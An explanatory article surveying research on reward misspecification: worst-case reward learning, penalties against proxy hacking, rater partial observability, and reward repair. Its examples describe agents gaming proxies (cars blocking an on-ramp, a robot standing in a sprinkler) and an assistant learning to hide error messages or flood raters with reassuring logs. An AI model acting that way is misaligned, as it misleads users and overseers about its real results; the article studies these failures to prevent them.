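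An observer who doesn't know the true reward can't compute this distance. But if the observer's assumptions are right, the true reward is one of the consistent rewards, so the observer can consider the worst case among them.

### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most algorithms pick an arbitrary consistent reward and treat it as the true one. They also find the condition on f and g hard to check and too coarse, because it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. They instead define a loss L(R,y) for making choice y when R is the true reward, and choose the y that minimises

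max L(R,y) over all R in the feasible set.

The smallest achievable value of this maximum is a certificate, because it bounds the true loss even when the true reward is unknown. They call this value the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the intended use. If it is too large, the user needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose a learner observes the demonstrator in B and knows every reward except the one for staying in A, which is some x between 0 and 1. The learner starts in A and can either stay there, for a return of 2x, or go to B and stay, for a return of 1. Under the true reward, staying in A loses 1 if x is 0, and going to B loses 1 if x is 1. The policy that leaves A with probability 1/3 at each step and then stays in B loses at most 0.5 whatever x is, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

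Finding the best worst-case choice can be difficult, so Lazzati and Metelli designed their algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of estimating the difference in return between two policies. It uses demonstrations of bounded suboptimality and comparisons of trajectories or policies. The feasible rewards form a convex set, so the algorithm can find the smallest and largest possible differences, m and M. It outputs the midpoint (M + m)/2 as its estimate and the certificate (M − m)/2 as a bound on the estimate's error.

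When the policies and transition probabilities are estimated from data, the true error exceeds the exact certificate by at most ε with high probability. The amount of data needed grows as 1/ε² and polynomially in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof requires that some reward satisfy all the feedback with a positive margin.

Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road, where a person named Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task was to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, a true difference of 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the possible values to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned 0.2 with a certificate of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

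The actual error was only 0.19, but six pieces of feedback were too few to show which policy Alice preferred. Without the certificate, a user could easily have read the answer of 0.2 as a preference for steering right.

### Staying close to a known policy

Worst-case choices can be very cautious because every consistent reward counts equally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the fact that designers usually choose a reward because it works well for ordinary behaviour. In the paper, the proxy is the reward that the learner optimises, and a base policy represents ordinary behaviour. The proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if optimising it can give a lower true return than the base policy does.

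This definition is less strict than that of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, because the two rewards may disagree about many policies as long as the learner does at least as well as before. It also excludes cases such as optimising the negative of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy.

In one of their examples, a designer wants self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute and rewards them for the average speed of traffic. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on this reward block a highway on-ramp, so traffic already on the highway moves fast while the cars behind them on the ramp wait forever.

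The 0.6 reward is hackable in this sense too. If the base policy starts in A and chooses both actions equally often, the correlation between the true reward and the 0.6 reward is 0.76. With returns multiplied by 1 − γ, as Laidlaw and colleagues define them, the base policy's true return is 0.25, and optimising the 0.6 reward lowers the true return to 0.

Their remedy is to penalise the learner for departing from the base policy. In standard units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. A learner can raise the proxy by raising only this remainder, but not by much if it visits the same states and actions as before. If μ is a policy's occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √χ², where

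χ² = Σ μ_π(s,a)² / μ_base(s,a) − 1.

Therefore

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. The learner should maximise its proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). If the right-hand side is positive, the true return must have risen.

In the two rooms, λ is 0.26, and the best a learner can do is keep the base policy, so the penalty prevents both the harm and any improvement. If λ is below about 0.14, the learner departs from the base policy and its true return falls. If the base policy is the demonstrator that never leaves B, any visit to A makes the penalty infinite, so the learner can only copy the demonstrator.

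Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's action probabilities have changed. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, action probabilities and occupancy measures are equivalent, but in longer tasks, small changes in the actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to KL because it penalises rare behaviour much more severely.

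They compared the penalties on five tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic, training a language model, and watering tomatoes in a grid where standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
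|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The learner did worse than the base policy on every task without a penalty, and better on every task with the χ² penalty on occupancy, though only slightly in the pandemic task. These scores use the best penalty weight for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know that weight.

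### Raters who see only part of what happens

A reward learned from human feedback can be wrong even with unlimited data if the people giving the feedback can't see everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, study raters who compare trajectories with Boltzmann noise but see only observations. A rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected return under that belief. If the observations are a fixed function of what happened, an algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will learn

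G_obs(trajectory) = the rater's expected return, given what the rater saw,

up to an added constant, instead of the true return G. More comparisons only make the estimate of G_obs more precise.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a failure is worth −1, or −1.2 if the assistant hides the error, because the user then takes longer to fix it. Half of all attempts fail. The average return is 0 if the assistant reports its errors and −0.1 if it hides them. A rater who sees no message thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, so values the trajectory at −0.6. The learned return is therefore 0.2 for hiding errors and 0 for reporting them, and training favours hiding them.

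Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can look better than a reference policy while being worse. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the return of a policy's trajectories, counting underestimates as zero, and define E⁻ likewise for underestimates. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks at least as good as the reference and has a higher E⁺. In "overjustification", the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return than the reference. For example, an assistant might fill the screen with logs that reassure the rater but make the output worse for the user.

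If a policy is worse than the reference but looks at least as good, it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. This is because a policy's apparent return minus its true return equals E⁺ − E⁻, and this difference must be larger for the worse policy than for the reference. The argument doesn't assume any intention to deceive, and it applies to any learner that optimises the raters' approval.

If the observer knows how raters form beliefs, the comparisons sometimes determine the true return. Lang and colleagues find cases where this holds even when the model of the raters' beliefs has small errors. In other cases, some of the rewards consistent with the comparisons have optimal policies with arbitrarily high regret. Raters in those cases need to see more, because interpreting their answers better is not enough.

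### Repairing a flawed reward

When raters can judge whole trajectories, their comparisons can correct a reward that is only partly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction.

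Many corrections can fit the same comparisons. The method keeps the correction small where the original reward already ranks two trajectories correctly. Where the original reward ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the rejected trajectory's reward and leaving the preferred trajectory's reward unchanged.

The 0.6 reward shows why this helps. A learner trained on it from A always stays, which returns 1.2. Suppose the reference policy always moves, which returns 2/3 under the same reward. A rater with the true reward prefers the reference. The method can match this preference by lowering the reward for staying in A below 1/3, and the learner's best policy is then to go to B and stay there. The method could also match it by raising both rewards for moving by 0.4, but the learner's best policy would then be to move forever, as the reference does.

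Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, with other ways to correct the proxy, and with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. After two rounds, the repaired reward gave better policies than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. In a larger test with nine runs per method, no alternative was significantly better than the repaired reward after the first round.

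On the tomato task, 1,800 comparisons were not enough to learn a good reward from scratch. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes always won the comparisons, so the algorithm learned to reward every visit to a tomato, and the robot kept returning to the same plant.

The method needs a proxy that contains some useful information. It failed on the tomato task when the proxy was a random function. On the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually lowered the true return. The labels came from a simulated rater who knew the true reward, so these results don't show how well the method works when raters miss part of what happens.

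Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the learner's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of every pair of trajectories from the two policies, based on how much each trajectory loses through suboptimal actions. Under these assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. It is also unhackable in the stricter sense, but only when the set of policies consists of the learned policy and the reference.
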